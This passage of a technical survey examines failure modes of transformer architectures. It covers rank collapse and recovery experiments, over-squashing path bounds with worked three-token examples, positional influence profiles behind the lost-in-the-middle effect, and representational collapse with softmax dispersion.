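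The paper recommends starting in that region and using skip connections, because they can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. According to its gradient formula, however, spread-out attention makes the query and key gradients vanish as sequences grow, even if the tokens are diverse. Training can still begin because gradients reach the token vectors through the skip connections, and the first update then breaks the symmetry that the calculation assumes.

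### Collapse during training

A network whose tokens are distinct at initialisation can still collapse during training. *KiteNorm* describes a 12-layer decoder with normalisation after the skip connection, trained at a high learning rate. Early in training its tokens aligned, the variance of their coordinates rose, and the run diverged. Multiplying the outputs of attention and the MLP by a small enough factor reversed both changes before the model diverged. The timing doesn't establish whether the growing variance caused the alignment.

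In October 2026, Hofmann and Mäder tested whether a collapsed network can be repaired. They trained decoders with 12 layers (about 9 million parameters) and 24 layers (about 11 million). They left the skip connection at full strength for 1,500 steps, then reduced it to 2 per cent over the next 1,500. They counted a network as collapsed when the stable rank of its last layer, computed after subtracting the mean token, fell below 1.5.

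A low stable rank doesn't mean that the differences between tokens are small, but other measurements show that the collapse was severe. The collapsed networks' prediction error was close to that of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Their attention was almost uniform, with an entropy of 94 to 99 per cent of the maximum, compared with 65 to 69 per cent in healthy networks. In 17 of the 18 collapsed networks, the query and key gradients were below $10^{-6}$ in every layer, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. None of the 18 recovered in 4,000 further steps of ordinary training.

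The researchers next tried to push the tokens apart by adding a term to the loss. One term rewarded a higher stable rank, but its gradient faded as the rank approached 1. Another had a gradient that did not fade, and a third penalised high cosine similarity between tokens. With the skip connection still weak, none of them restored the rank in any network, even when weighted more heavily.

The non-fading term had a substantial gradient, about 9 per cent as large as that of the prediction task. But it was concentrated in the early layers and almost absent near the output, where the collapse became complete. The early layers regained some variety, but the later ones lost it again.

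Gradually restoring the skip connection brought the rank back in all 18 networks. When the researchers restored it in a single step, the query and key gradients rose about ten-million-fold or more before any weight had changed. Collapse had begun at a skip connection strength of 0.02 to 0.03, but the networks recovered only at strengths between 0.25 and 1. Waiting longer to restore the connection slowed or prevented recovery. Even after the rank had recovered, the networks predicted worse than healthy ones at the same training step, perhaps partly because they had lost training time.

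When Hofmann and Mäder instead raised the learning rate sixteenfold for 200 steps, with the skip connection intact, the rank fell but the query and key gradients did not vanish. All eight networks regained their rank without intervention. At thirty-two times the normal learning rate, none did so within 4,000 steps, although their rank was rising.

Hofmann and Mäder don't claim that added loss terms always fail against rank collapse. They used small networks and one stream of training data, and they never produced a lasting collapse with an intact skip connection. Gradient measurements also predicted recovery no better than the rise in prediction error did.

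### Token similarity in trained models

Tokens become more alike with depth in some trained models but not in others. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, measured the size of the deviation relative to the mean token, the average cosine, and the effective rank in pretrained models. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, after scaling them to sum to 1. In the larger image models, all trained on ImageNet, tokens became more alike with depth, although the effective rank stayed fairly high in those with 12 layers. In a small image model they became less alike, and in a BERT model the measures went up and down.

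Dovonon and colleagues use a simplified model to show how tokens can become either more or less alike. The model repeats one layer with fixed attention weights and a skip connection. Suppose two tokens, each a single number, give 0.75 of their attention to themselves and 0.25 to each other. With value weight $w$, each layer multiplies their mean by $1+w$ and their difference by $1+0.5w$. If $w$ is 1, the factors are 2 and 1.5, so the difference shrinks relative to the mean and the tokens become relatively more alike. If $w$ is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the difference grows relative to the mean. The analysis requires every attention weight to be positive, which rules out causal masks, and it uses the same weights in every layer, unlike real networks.

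In large decoders, the entropy of the token matrix drops sharply in the middle layers and later recovers, a pattern researchers call a compression valley. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models of 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They computed the entropy from the squared singular values, without subtracting the mean token. The drop coincided with the first token's vector growing to thousands of times its usual length.

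One very long vector is enough to cause such a drop. If its squared length is $M$, the largest squared singular value is at least $M$, whatever the other tokens are. The table compares two artificial sets of 1,000 tokens. In the first set, the first token has length 1,000, the others have length 1, and all are at right angles to each other. In the second set, every token has length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.99.

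| Measure | One very long token | Nearly parallel tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.99 |
| Deviation as a share of the token matrix | 99.95% | 10% |
| Entropy of squared singular values, in bits | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Effective rank | 63 | 331 |

The set with the long token scores as more collapsed on both entropy-based measures, even though its tokens differ in direction as much as possible.

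Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the role of the long vector by removing the first layer's MLP output for the first token in Llama 3 8B. The vector no longer grew, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The valley in entropy therefore does not show that ordinary tokens have become alike. In unmodified models, the other tokens' vectors grow longer in the last layers and the entropy recovers, which could not happen if the tokens had become identical. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that the extreme values appear abruptly in one layer, then keep a stable direction and reduce the diversity of the representations.

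Other measurements suggest that tokens are more similar in late layers. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports rising covariance between tokens and falling effective rank in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Covariance also grows when vectors get longer, so part of the rise may reflect longer vectors rather than more similar directions.

*Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.61 between tokens at layer 8 of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. This corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees, so by this measure the tokens were clearly aligned but still far from identical. The effective rank at that layer was only 4.2 in one analysis and 3.2 in another, based on a small set of sentences.

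## Over-squashing: how strongly the last token depends on each earlier one

An earlier token can affect a decoder's prediction only if the last token's final vector depends on it. Over-squashing, a term from the study of graph neural networks, means that this dependence is very weak.

### The bottleneck in graph neural networks

A graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds. Each node has a vector, which every layer updates using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. After ten layers, a node's vector can depend on every node up to ten edges away. In 2020, Alon and Yahav pointed out that the number of such nodes can grow exponentially with the number of layers, while the vector that summarises them stays the same size. In a tree where each node draws on three others, ten layers bring information from 59,049 nodes ten edges away into one vector.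 Alon and Yahav found that graph networks could not fit even their training data on tasks with sufficiently long-range dependencies, as Lee recounts in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025).

Topping and colleagues made the idea measurable in 2022 by taking the derivative of one node's vector with respect to another node's input. In Lee's account, their bound for two nodes $i$ and $s$ exactly $r$ edges apart has the form

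$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_i^{(r)}}{\partial x_s}\right\| \le c^r\,(A^r)_{is}.$$

Here $A$ is the matrix of edge weights, and $c$ limits how much the learned functions in one layer can amplify a difference in their inputs. The entry $(A^r)_{is}$ adds up the weights of all routes of $r$ steps from $s$ to $i$, where the weight of a route is the product of its edge weights. In the tree, only one route leads to $i$ from a node ten steps away. If every node averages its three inputs, that route's weight is $(1/3)^{10} = 1/59{,}049$. A single edge joining two dense clusters also forms a bottleneck, which can make derivatives small even between nodes that are only a few steps apart.

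The derivative doesn't fully capture the problem that Alon and Yahav described. A node that sums its inputs has a derivative of 1 with respect to each of them, however many there are. But 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 give the same sum, so the node still loses information.

### Paths through a causal transformer

A causal transformer can be viewed as a graph whose nodes are the tokens. Each token has an edge to itself and to every later token, weighted by attention. With full attention, information from every earlier token can reach the last one in a single layer. It can also travel indirectly, for example from token 1 to token 5 in one layer and from token 5 to the last token in the next.

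Barbero and colleagues bounded the total effect of these paths, holding the attention weights fixed and treating each normalisation as division by a constant. They also left out the value matrices, each of which would multiply the attention weights by at most the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The proof starts with one layer. If token $i$'s vector changes by a small amount, attention passes on a fraction $p_{ji}/\beta_1$ of the change to token $j$, where $\beta_1$ is the constant for the normalisation before attention. The skip connection passes on the whole change if $j = i$ and nothing otherwise. The combined factor is

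$$a_{ji} = \frac{p_{ji}}{\beta_1} + \delta_{ji},$$

where $\delta_{ji}$ is 1 if $j = i$ and 0 otherwise. The MLP and its skip connection then multiply the change by at most $\lambda/\beta_2 + 1$, where $\lambda$ is the MLP's Lipschitz constant and $\beta_2$ the constant for the normalisation before it.

Over $L$ layers, the chain rule multiplies these factors along each path and adds up the paths. With $x_i$ for the input vector of token $i$ and $y_n$ for the last token's final vector, this gives

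$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le C \sum_{i\le k_1\le\dots\le k_{L-1}\le n} a^{(L)}_{n,k_{L-1}}\cdots a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\,a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\beta_3}\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta_2}+1\Big)^{L},$$

where $\beta_3$ is the constant for the final normalisation. The positions $k_1, k_2, \dots$ never decrease, because the causal mask lets information move only forwards. The formula in the original theorem has one intermediate position too many, but the paper later uses the equivalent matrix form, in which the sum is the entry in row $n$ and column $i$ of

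$$\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\beta_1}P^{(L)}\Big)\cdots\Big(I+\tfrac{1}{\beta_1}P^{(1)}\Big).$$

Within each factor, all rows have the same sum, so dividing the factor by that sum gives a matrix whose rows sum to 1. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) writes the bound as a constant times one entry of a product of these row-stochastic matrices. The last row of the product gives each input token's share of the bound.

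### Three tokens with uniform attention

Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and $\beta_1 = 1$. Dividing $I + P$ by 2 gives an equal average of attention and the skip connection:

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0\\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

After two layers, token 2 can influence token 3 along two paths. It can stay in place and then move, with weight 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/8, or move first and then stay, with weight 1/6 × 2/3 = 1/9. These weights add up to about 0.24. Token 1 has three paths with a total weight of 0.32, and token 3 has a single path with weight 0.44.

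| Layers | Paths from tokens 1, 2, 3 | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 10, 4, 1 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 36, 8, 1 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 78, 12, 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Barbero and colleagues say early tokens have an advantage because they have more paths. But a token's weight also depends on how much each path carries. Token 2 gains a path with every layer, but its weight falls after the third layer because each path carries less.

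Some models represent a text by averaging the final-layer vectors of all its tokens instead of using only the last token's vector. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* extends the bound to this case by averaging each column of the matrix product. In the example, the shares after two layers are then 0.59, 0.27 and 0.15. Averaging favours the first token even more, because token 1 influences all three final vectors while token 3 influences only its own.

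### The limit in which only the first token matters

One can read the last row of the matrix product as a random walk backwards through the text, starting at the last token. At each layer, the walk stays put with probability one half and otherwise jumps to a token chosen according to the attention weights. It can never move to a later token, so once it reaches the first token it stays there. If every token after the first gives some weight to an earlier one, the walk almost surely ends at the first token.

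Barbero and colleagues use this to argue that, with unlimited depth, the final vector depends only on the first token. They assume that

- every layer has the same attention weights,
- every token after the first gives weight to at least two tokens,
- the MLPs have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the normalisations inside the layers have no effect, and
- the final normalisation divides by $4^L$.

The last assumption is strong, since it requires the final normalisation in a 12-layer network to divide by about 17 million. This factor cancels the growth of the bound, which doubles in each layer's attention step and again in its MLP step. Without it, the bound for token 3 in the example would be $(8/3)^L$, which grows with depth even though the token's share falls to zero.

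Under these assumptions, the derivatives with respect to every token after the first do tend to zero. The proposition also includes the claim that the derivative with respect to the first token is 1, but an upper bound that tends to 1 can't prove this. For example, an MLP that computes $f(x) = -x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it would cancel its skip connection and set every token to zero, so the output would not depend on the first token either.

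*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a related result, that in attention without skip connections each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token.

Whether skip connections prevent the limit depends on how much attention adds to them. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) lets attention's share of the average vary from layer to layer. If the query, key and value matrices satisfy certain bounds, the first token takes all the weight in the limit exactly when these shares add up to infinity over all layers. This therefore happens with a constant share of one half. If a total share of 1 is instead divided evenly among more and more layers, the weights in the three-token example approach 0.30, 0.19 and 0.51, so the last token keeps the largest weight.

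### Early tokens and distant tokens

In graph networks, over-squashing often means insensitivity to distant nodes, which is how Hankemeier and Schilling (2026) define it in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention*. But in a deep enough transformer with uniform attention, the first token gets the largest share of the bound of Barbero and colleagues, even though it is farthest from the end of the text. Later tokens lose their share, including those right next to the last token. The bound therefore does not imply that transformers become insensitive to distant tokens.

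Distance matters if the attention weights depend on it. If each of the three tokens attends equally to itself and its immediate predecessor only, the last token's weights on them after two layers are 0.06, 0.38 and 0.56. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that positional encodings that favour recent tokens shift influence towards the end of the text. The result assumes that, without these encodings, later tokens attend to the beginning no more than earlier tokens do. ALiBi is one encoding that favours recent tokens, because it lowers each attention score in proportion to distance.

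### Better recall at both ends of a prompt

In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and several documents, and varied the position of the document that contained the answer. The models answered best when that document was near the beginning or end of the prompt, a pattern known as "lost in the middle". Barbero and colleagues attribute this to the many paths from early tokens to the last one, and to models learning in training to favor recent tokens.

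Newer theories attribute part of the advantage at the end to the skip connection instead. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived an exact formula for uniform causal attention with a skip connection. Let $\alpha$ be attention's share in each layer and $x$ the position in the text, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. For long texts, the density of influence on the last token is

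$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^L\,\delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{L}\binom{L}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{L-r}\,\frac{(\ln\frac1x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

Here $\delta(1-x)$ is a spike at the last token, which comes from the path that skips attention in every layer, and $r$ is the number of layers in which a path uses attention. The term for $r = 1$ is the same at every position, and the terms for larger $r$ fall from the beginning of the text to the end. With two or more layers, the formula therefore gives a declining curve with a spike at the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that this differs from the broad U-shape seen in trained models.

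The formula's shape also depends strongly on $\alpha$. For 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, it gives roughly these weights:

| Attention's share $\alpha$ | First token | Middle token | Next-to-last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000000007 | 0.00000006 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.1, tokens at both ends have more influence than those in the middle, but when it is 0.5, the last token has no more influence than a middle one. Chowdhury describes the U-shape as inevitable and the influence of middle tokens as factorially small, of order $1/(L-1)!$. That estimate applies to a model without skip connections. With skip connections and $\alpha = 0.1$, a middle token still has almost half the influence it would have if all tokens had equal influence.

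In *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, Huan and Yuan (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, tokens at both ends of the sequence have more influence than those in the middle. They stress that neither the causal mask nor the skip connection guarantees this U-shape by itself. In the three-token example, it appears only at depths of two and three layers.

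Chowdhury tested the formula by measuring derivatives in Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, before training. The ranking of positions matched the prediction with a correlation of 0.99, and removing RoPE hardly changed the result. In the trained model, influence was still highest at both ends of the input, but the highest value was about 1,000 times the lowest, up from about 100 times before training. The peak at the end also widened to cover the last 10 to 15 per cent of the tokens. The skip connection can therefore explain a spike at the last token without any training, while the wider advantage of recent text appears to be learned, as Barbero and colleagues proposed.

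The trained model also had sharp local peaks. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, the peaks appeared at the boundaries. The untrained model had no such peaks, so position alone doesn't explain them.

Herasimchyk and colleagues made the most extensive comparison with trained models, covering ten models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They estimated attention's share in each layer from the sizes of the vectors before and after attention. They used these shares and average attention patterns to predict how much each position influences the output, then compared the predictions with measured derivatives. They expressed the error as the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move for the predicted profile to match the measured one.

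| Assumption about the skip connection | Average error |
|---|---|
| No skip connection | 0.62 |
| Attention and skip connection each count for half | 0.60 |
| Shares measured in each layer | 0.09 |

The half-and-half average that Barbero and colleagues used for their limiting result thus described these models almost as badly as omitting the skip connection. The measured shares worked much better, and the model also predicted the direction of change in all 24 comparisons where the researchers strengthened or weakened attention. For the models with ALiBi, the measured shares were the only information about the text's content that the prediction used.

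These results are about derivatives and don't establish how a token's influence relates to retrieval accuracy. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave that connection to future work, and Chowdhury doesn't claim that the derivative measures retrieval accuracy.

### What the bound leaves out

Changing a token also changes how much attention it receives. Hankemeier and Schilling point out that Barbero and colleagues omit this effect, and they derive the full derivative for one attention layer. With vectors written as columns, so that $v_j = W_V x_j$ and $k_j = W_K x_j$, their result for two different tokens simplifies to

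$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = p_{ij}\left(W_V + \frac{(v_j-o_i)\,q_i^\top W_K}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\right).$$

The first term is the one in the path bound. The second comes from the key of token $j$ and can be much larger. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the tokens (0, 5) and (0, −5), reads their scores from the first coordinate and outputs the weighted average of the second coordinate. If the weights were fixed, raising the first token's first coordinate would have no effect. But the weights depend on that coordinate, so a small increase shifts attention towards the first token and changes the output by 2.5 times the increase. The path bound would allow a change of at most 0.5 times the increase.

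The two terms can also cancel, so the true derivative can be smaller than the one with fixed weights. But both contain the factor $p_{ij}$, so a token that receives almost no attention has little direct influence unless its value or the query is very large. Barbero and colleagues note that the bound could include the changing weights but would be more complicated. Chowdhury argues that the effect of the changing weights vanishes in untrained networks, so omitting them would mainly be a problem for trained ones.

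Hankemeier and Schilling study traffic forecasting, where every time step can attend to every other, and find no bias towards the first step. The bound on one step's influence on another, averaged over all source positions, falls in inverse proportion to the sequence length, while the skip connection keeps each step's influence on itself constant.

The path bound also simplifies normalisation, whose effect no single constant can describe for all tokens. Rescaling a vector to a fixed length divides small sideways changes by the vector's original length and removes changes along its own direction. In large decoders, the first token's vector grows to thousands of times its usual length. Normalisation then reduces a change in it thousands of times more than an equal change in an ordinary vector. This works against the advantage that the bound gives the first token.

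Even with correct constants, the bound can show that the output is insensitive to a token but not that it is sensitive, because a large bound is compatible with a small or zero derivative. A small derivative at a particular input also does not prove that the model has lost information about the token. For example, $\tanh(10x)$ has a slope of less than a ten-millionth at both −1 and 1, but its values there are almost exactly −1 and 1. Similarly, a network's output could barely change when a token's vector changes slightly, yet change substantially when one word replaces another.

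### Attempts to reduce over-squashing

The evidence that reducing over-squashing improves the results of graph networks is weak. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, report that architectural changes intended to reduce over-squashing did not significantly improve performance. They suggest that the information a task needs often lies within a few steps of each node, so a network loses little by ignoring the rest. *Oversmoothing, “Oversquashing”, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) gives counterexamples to common beliefs about over-squashing.

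Kormann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about over-smoothing, the graph counterpart of rank collapse. On Cora, a standard dataset of linked scientific papers, the accuracy of an ordinary graph network fell from 77.1 per cent with 2 layers to 31.9 per cent with 16. A design that resists over-smoothing reached 76.3 per cent with 64 layers, slightly below the ordinary network with 2. This argument may apply less to language models, since the answer to a question about a long document can be thousands of tokens away from the question.

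Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, tried to improve the flow of information in causal transformers. They call the indirect paths between two tokens the *runway*. In the three-token example, 13 per cent of token 1's influence on token 3 passes through token 2 after two layers, and 29 per cent after four. Token 3's attention weight on token 2 controls how much information it takes from token 2, but can't separate out what token 2 has already absorbed from token 1.

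Lee and Clark are concerned that the same content reaches a token many times. If all tokens have absorbed the same vector, it adds the same term to every key, and softmax cancels that term, as in the proof of rank collapse. Attention therefore can't single out this shared part, and averaging passes it on unchanged. But their experiments use RoPE, so the cancellation there isn't exact.

Their remedy compares each earlier token $m$ with the token just before the receiving token $d$. If the two are similar, the method assumes that $m$'s content has already arrived indirectly and reduces its attention weight. With $h$ for the vectors it compares and $\sigma$ for the sigmoid function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, the new weight is proportional to

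$$p_{dm}\,\bigl(1-\sigma(h_{d-1}^\top h_m)\bigr).$$

This reduction does not apply to the weights of token $d$ and its immediate predecessor. The method then rescales all weights to sum to 1. It adds no parameters.

Lee and Clark trained models with 50 to 750 million parameters, with and without this change. In one test, the models had to find a five-digit number hidden in a text. At 1,280 tokens, compared with 1,024 in training, the modified 450-million-parameter model succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time and the standard one less than 20 per cent. At 1,216 tokens, the standard model did worst when the number was in the middle of the text, but the modified model did not have this weakness.

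The gains were much smaller at the training length, about 0.02 in prediction error, and performance got worse on one of five reasoning benchmarks. Training was also 31 per cent slower. As evidence for their explanation, Lee and Clark report that tokens stayed more distinct through the early and middle layers, but this measures similarity between tokens, not the last token's sensitivity to each input. Comparing the current token's predecessor with each earlier token worked no better than using an average of all preceding tokens, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a precise estimate of what the runway has carried.

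## Representational collapse: long sequences that end in nearly the same vector

Over-squashing concerns tiny changes to one token vector. Adding a whole token changes a prompt much more, but if the sequence is long, even that can leave the final vector almost where it was. Suppose a sequence consists of a start token with value 0 and $n$ further tokens with value 1, and the last token attends equally to all of them. Attention then outputs the average, $n/(n+1)$. Another token with value 1 raises this average by

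$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}-\frac{n}{n+1}=\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

| Number of 1s | Average | Average with one more 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90909 | 0.91667 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.990099 | 0.990196 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.999001 | 0.999002 | 0.000001 |

The difference falls with the square of $n$ because the average is already close to 1. If half the earlier tokens were 0s, another 1 would move the average by about $0.5/n$. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 500 times as much. Repeating a single token is therefore an especially bad case.

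### The theorem and its proof

Barbero and colleagues extended this observation to networks with many layers. Their theorem compares a sequence of $n$ tokens that ends in some token $a$ with the same sequence followed by a second $a$. It assumes that the model stays fixed as $n$ grows, that token vectors and attention scores stay bounded, and that the effect of position on the scores fades to zero with distance. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, the last-token vectors of the two sequences then differ by less than $\epsilon$ once $n$ is large enough, but the theorem does not estimate how large $n$ must be.

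Because of the causal mask, the first $n$ tokens have the same vectors in both sequences at every layer. The proof compares the extra token's vector with that of the token just before it.

If all scores lie within a range of width $\delta$, no token can receive an attention weight above $e^\delta/n$. Without positional information, this is enough for the first layer. Let $o$ be the attention output for the last token of the shorter sequence, $v_a$ the value vector of $a$, and $w$ the weight of the extra token. The output for the longer sequence is $(1-w)\,o + w\,v_a$, so the change is

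$$w\,(v_a - o), \qquad w \le \frac{e^\delta}{n+1},$$

which vanishes as $n$ grows.

With positional information, the scores of the earlier tokens also change, because each is one place further from the end of the longer sequence. But positional effects fade with distance, so beyond some distance $D$ the scores are almost the same in both sequences. The $D$ nearest tokens may have quite different scores, but together they hold at most $De^\delta/n$ of the weight. With $D$ fixed and $n$ growing, the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of attention weights therefore approaches zero. Both sets multiply the same bounded value vectors, so the outputs converge too.

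The skip connection adds the vector of $a$ in both cases. Normalisation and the MLP are continuous, so they map nearly equal inputs to nearly equal outputs. The last tokens therefore enter the second layer with vectors that are close but no longer equal. Their queries and scores are also close, so the same argument applies to this layer and every later one. Each layer can enlarge the gap, so a deeper network may need a longer sequence to bring the final vectors within the same tolerance.

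### Why the last token must be repeated

If the two sequences ended in different tokens, the skip connection could preserve the difference. After a long run of 1s, attention outputs about 1 whether the final token is a 1 or a 0. The skip connection then adds the token's own value, giving about 2 for a final 1 and about 1 for a final 0, at any length. Barbero and colleagues introduce their result with the intuition that sequences differing only in the last token become alike, but the theorem doesn't cover such pairs.

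*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a more extreme limit, in which the context matters only through its overall statistics. Apart from those statistics, the final vector at any fixed depth depends only on the last token, so the model generates each new token as if the previous one were its only input.

### The link to rank collapse

The shorter sequence is the beginning of the longer one, so the two vectors in the theorem are the last two rows of the longer sequence's token matrix. If all tokens of that sequence converge, these two must as well. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the deviation, measured as the square root of its summed squared entries, is below $\Delta/2$, each of the two vectors lies within $\Delta/2$ of the mean token, so they are less than $\Delta$ apart.

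Rank collapse implies representational collapse only when one sequence contains the other, and even then the converse fails. With uniform causal attention and no skip connection, one layer turns the tokens 0, 1, 1, 1, … into 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …. With 1,000 ones, the last two outputs are only a millionth apart, but the early tokens remain scattered, and the deviation of the whole matrix rises from 1.00 to about 1.26.

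### Softmax dispersion

The bound $e^\delta/n$ has consequences beyond this theorem. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show that if the scores stay within a range of width $\delta$, every attention weight satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n}\le p_j\le\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

They call the result dispersion: as the number of tokens grows, each token's share tends to zero, however relevant the token is.

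Attention scores stay bounded in a fixed model with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers. There are finitely many input vectors, attention's weighted average of the value vectors stays inside their convex hull, and a continuous MLP maps a closed, bounded region to another one. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed limits at every layer, regardless of sequence length. A rotation such as RoPE doesn't change this, since it preserves their norms.

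The bound can still be too loose to matter. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through Google's Gemma 7B and found that the score range averaged 5.82 across heads. In a head with that range, no attention weight can exceed $337/n$, or about 8 per cent at 4,000 tokens. But the widest range was 32.74, and for a head with that range the bound stays above 1, the largest value a weight can have, until the text exceeds 160 trillion tokens.

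Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6 per cent on 16 items to 81.3 per cent on 256, 53.8 per cent on 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on 16,384. Sharpening the attention whenever its entropy was high raised accuracy on 1,024 items to 57.7 per cent. They stress that this adjustment only delays dispersion.

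Both results hold for a fixed model as the length grows. For any given maximum length, some model might still keep the relevant sequences well apart. In the opening example, an MLP that multiplied its input by $(n+1)(n+2)$ would restore the difference to 1, but a fixed MLP can't do this for every $n$. Larger query and key weights similarly postpone dispersion by widening the range of scores, but Veličković and colleagues warn that such weights also promote overfitting and make the wrong item more likely to get the highest score.

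### Whether RoPE satisfies the assumption about position

Dispersion alone doesn't make the final vectors converge. Each weight can shrink to nothing while the total weight on a large group of tokens stays the same. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with the scores 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. However long these sequences are, the absolute differences between their attention weights add up to

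$$2\,\frac{e-1}{e+1}\approx 0.92,$$

out of a possible maximum of 2.

One can turn this into a case where the theorem's conclusion fails. Suppose a text alternates between tokens with values 1 and −1, and a head gives a score of 1 to tokens at an even distance and 0 to tokens at an odd distance. If the text ends in a 1, the head gives the 1s more weight and outputs about 0.46. Repeating the last token moves every earlier token one place further away, so the −1s now get more weight and the output is about −0.46. The two outputs stay about 0.92 apart at any length because the positional effect doesn't fade.

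RoPE's doesn't fade either. For a fixed query and key, the RoPE score at distance $r$ is a sum of waves,

$$\sum_k c_k\cos(\theta_k r+\varphi_k),$$

with one wave for each pair of coordinates. A finite sum of waves keeps returning close to its earlier values, so it can settle down only if it was constant from the start. Strictly speaking, RoPE therefore satisfies the assumption only when position has no effect on the score at all.

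The proof needs a slightly weaker condition, that moving the last token by one place hardly changes the scores of distant tokens. RoPE's slow rotations nearly meet this condition, but its fastest one turns by one radian per token. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave an exact treatment of RoPE to future research. They had relied on a claim that RoPE's influence decays with distance, but later work showed that this depends on special conditions.

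To support their result, they report that the distance shrank in an untrained layer with random queries, keys and values, under four treatments of position, including RoPE. This is weak evidence for the assumption, because spread-out averages of independent random values are all close to zero, and so close to each other, even if their weights differ.

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) avoid the assumption in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They compare two sequences of equal length with the same last token. For any $\epsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$, the same for every length, such that changing at most that fraction of the other tokens changes the output probabilities by at most $\epsilon$. The result only requires continuous layers and bounded positional encodings, which include RoPE.

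The causal mask makes this harder to prove than for encoders. Changing the first token can alter the next few tokens considerably, because they have few others to attend to. The proof therefore shows at each layer that all but a small fraction of the tokens remain close, and that the last token does too.

Their theorem also shows that RoPE doesn't prevent collapse when a prompt repeats one token. If a prompt is a start token followed by $n$ copies of another token, replacing the start token with one more copy changes only one token out of $n+1$, so for large $n$ the final vector barely moves. Without a start token, a model with RoPE gives the same final vector for any number of copies. The final vectors for $n$ and $n+1$ copies after a start token both approach this common vector as $n$ grows, so they also approach each other. This argument doesn't apply to the alternating text, because repeating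 its last token shifts every earlier token relative to the end.

Pasten and colleagues also looked for such insensitivity in existing models. They gave each model a string of 190 zeros and 100 versions of it with one digit changed. None of the models changed its prediction for the next digit. But 0 is a reasonable continuation of all these strings, so identical predictions don't show that the vectors had converged.

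In their second, more telling test, they asked models whether short Python functions contained a syntax error, using pairs of prompts that differed in a single token. The correct answer was different for the two prompts in every pair, but Llama 3 8B responded differently in 21 per cent of the pairs and Microsoft's Phi-4 in none. The test can't show whether this happened because the vectors were too close or because the model failed to use the difference between them.

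### Scores that grow with length

The proof breaks down if the model multiplies its scores by a factor that grows with length, because their range is then no longer bounded. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies the scores by $s\log n$, where $s$ is a learned number for each head. This replaces $e^{z_j}$ in softmax with $n^{s z_j}$. If one token's score exceeds those of all $n-1$ others by $g$, its weight is

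$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\,n^{-sg}}.$$

As $n$ grows, this tends to 1 if $g$ is greater than $1/s$ and to 0 if $g$ is smaller. The table uses $s = 0.43$, so the threshold is about 2.3.

| Tokens | Lead of 5, ordinary softmax | Lead of 5, scaled | Lead of 2, ordinary softmax | Lead of 2, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
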